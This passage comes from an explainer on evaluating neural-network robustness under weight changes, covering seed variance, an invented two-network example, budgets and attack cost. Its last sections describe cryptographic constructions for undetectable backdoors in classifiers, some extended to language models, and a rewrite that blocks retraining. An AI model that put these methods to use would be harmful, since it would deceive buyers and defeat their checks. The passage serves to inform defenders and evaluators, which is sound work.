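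Results also vary by chance, and the amount depends on what is repeated. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on one CIFAR-10 network and measured 62.82% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.016 points. Repeating only the attack would therefore make almost any result look precise. Dangarikar and Merkel found that results can vary far more between training runs or random faults.

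The evaluator should train several networks where resources allow, damage the weights of several copies of each, and publish the individual results. An average robust accuracy of 40% could mean that every copy scores 40%, or that half score 55% and half score 25%, and someone who runs a single copy needs to know which is true.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator tests two networks, P and Q. All the numbers here are made up. Both networks have 86% clean accuracy, which never falls below 84% in the tests. The table gives their robust accuracy after weight changes of a given relative size:

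| Weight change | P, random | P, worst found | Q, random | Q, worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1% | 55% | 47% | 54% | 53% |
| 2% | 55% | 35% | 53% | 49% |
| 5% | 54% | 12% | 48% | 33% |
| 10% | 51% | 1% | 39% | 18% |

P and Q would tie on a leaderboard, and they are equally robust for an owner who never changes the weights. An owner who expects random errors but can rule out tampering should prefer P. An owner who receives the network through several contractors might prefer Q, which loses less robustness if one of them tampers with the weights.

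The owner may not know which kind of change to expect. Suppose the weights will change by 5%, and the probability that someone chose the change to do harm is $q$. The expected robust accuracy, in percent, is $54 - 42q$ for P and $48 - 15q$ for Q. The two are equal at $q = 6/27$, so P is better on average if the chance of tampering is below about 22%.

An average may be the wrong thing to maximise, though. Someone who needs at least 30% robust accuracy in every case has to reject P. Q qualifies with 33%, but a better search might find a case below 30%. If retraining either network with a new seed moved its random curve by 10 points, P's six-point advantage at 5% could be due to the seed.

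### Choosing a realistic budget

The budget should come from the weight changes the owner expects. For rounding, the evaluator can calculate it. If the grid has step size $s$ and the errors spread evenly between half a step down and half a step up, their typical size is $s/\sqrt{12}$. For a layer whose weights run from −0.5 to 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 around zero, rounding to 8 bits changes the weight vector by about 1.1% of its length, and rounding to 4 bits by about 19%.

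A deliberately chosen 19% change to the weights would probably remove all robustness, but 4-bit rounding did little harm to the ResNet-20 that Li and colleagues tested. The random and worst-case curves therefore need separate budgets. Once the rounded copy exists, it is better to test it directly than to estimate its score from either curve.

Memory faults are easier to describe by the number of flipped bits. A quantized ResNet-18 with 93 million stored bits would have about 93 flips at an error rate of one in a million. Fine-tuning has no natural limit on how far the weights can move, so the evaluator should state the data, learning rate and number of steps instead.

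For tampering, the budget is the largest difference from the original weights that the owner would accept. If the owner has no original to compare the copy with, no limit is justified, and the owner has to test the copy itself.

### The cost of nested attacks

Each point on these curves requires a new input attack. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one V100 graphics processor to run AutoAttack on one large CIFAR-10 network. Testing ten random copies at each of ten budgets would take up to 1,180 hours, or 49 days, on that processor. Newer hardware would be faster, and AutoAttack finishes sooner on weaker networks.

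The worst-case search also runs an attack at each step. If it takes 100 steps on 500 images, and each step starts with ten steps of PGD, the search needs about 550,000 gradient computations. Five restarts at each of eight budgets bring the total to 22 million, 110 times as many as a 20-step PGD test on 10,000 images. Lin writes that existing methods of attack and defence "remain computationally intensive", which limits their use on large models, and nesting one attack inside another makes this worse.

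An evaluator can save time with little loss by trying the original network's adversarial examples on each changed copy first, since any image whose adversarial example still fools the copy needs no further attack. PGD is enough for most of the remaining work, because a copy that does badly under PGD has already failed and only the copies that do well need the full set of attacks. Fewer images are also enough for a first look. With 1,000 images and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 55% from 33% but not from 54%.

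### When the search finds nothing

A failed search for harmful weights is weak evidence that none exist. The search can get stuck, as PGD on images can, and a defence can disrupt it, as TAR disrupted fine-tuning.

Some of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed for input attacks have counterparts in a search for harmful weight changes. If the changes can be any size, the search should bring robust accuracy close to zero, because it could in principle turn the network into any other with the same architecture. The changes it finds should also reduce robust accuracy more than random changes of the same size. A search that fails either check is too weak to support any conclusion, but passing both doesn't prove that it found the worst case. The report should therefore give the number of steps and restarts and call the result "the worst found". Only a certificate that covers changes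 to both weights and inputs could establish a lower bound on robust accuracy.

### Backdoors that testing can't find

A dishonest supplier can deliberately make the search for adversarial examples hopeless. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a backdoor, a hidden way to change the classifier's answer. It then tells paying applicants how to get their loans approved by slightly editing their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

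One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The supplier adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. The check fails on ordinary inputs, and the classifier classifies them normally. To use the backdoor, the supplier writes a valid signature into the input, and the checker changes the output.

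Triggering the checker without the secret key would require forging a signature, which is infeasible if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Cryptographers widely believe they do, but nobody has proved it. If they exist, no efficient test that only feeds in inputs and reads the answers can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the original. Someone who examines the weights might still recognize the checker.

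Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest supplier draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and learns only the output weights $w_i$. The dishonest supplier draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks the same but hides a secret vector $k$, chosen so that every $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input shifts each cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term changes sign, so a total of 3 becomes about −3 and the answer flips.

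Detecting this is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, based on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of random data.

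The supplier can follow the agreed training procedure exactly and tamper only with the random numbers. Outside machine learning, a widely used random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, has already turned out to have a backdoor, as Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four researchers, pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*.

### What the backdoor result means for a buyer

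A buyer can't rule out such a backdoor by testing a network's behavior, no matter how many input attacks they run. If the network uses random Fourier features, perturbing the weights doesn't help either, because any efficient test gives practically the same results on the clean and the backdoored network. High robust accuracy in a network from an untrusted supplier therefore shows robustness only against attackers who don't have the key.

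The result also means that, if the cryptographic assumption holds, a fast certifier that never issues a false certificate can't certify an honestly trained network of this kind against changes as large as those the backdoor uses. It must reject the backdoored network, which doesn't resist such changes, so certifying the honest one would distinguish the two, which the assumption rules out. Randomized smoothing avoids this limit because it certifies the smoothed classifier, not the network itself.

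These results show that a dishonest supplier could deliver a backdoored network that looks honestly trained, not that honestly trained networks contain backdoors. Anyone can search for ordinary adversarial examples without a key. AutoAttack therefore remains informative about a network whose training the owner controlled. It would also expose the weight changes that Yu and colleagues made.

The proof that covers access to the weights is also narrow. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it applies to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which doesn't describe pre-trained models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to larger models with cryptographic obfuscation, which scrambles a program to make its workings hard to read. Such constructions are still far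 from practical, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The same paper describes a backdoor that it claims no test could detect, even with unlimited computing power.

Retraining may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but has a zero gradient for every loss function. Gradient descent then never changes the network, though a buyer who tried to fine-tune it would probably notice that nothing happened. It is an open question whether the backdoors in random-feature networks can survive further training.

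Randomized smoothing can neutralize a backdoor if the noise is large compared with the changes that trigger it. But a supplier who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to need larger changes. Noise large enough to neutralize that backdoor may ruin the classifier's accuracy.

The buyer can also demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training algorithm. The buyer must then supply the random numbers or have some other assurance that they are genuine. Producing the proof takes the supplier considerably more computation than the training. This approach works only when the buyer already knows how to train the network and is paying for computing power, not when the supplier chooses the method.
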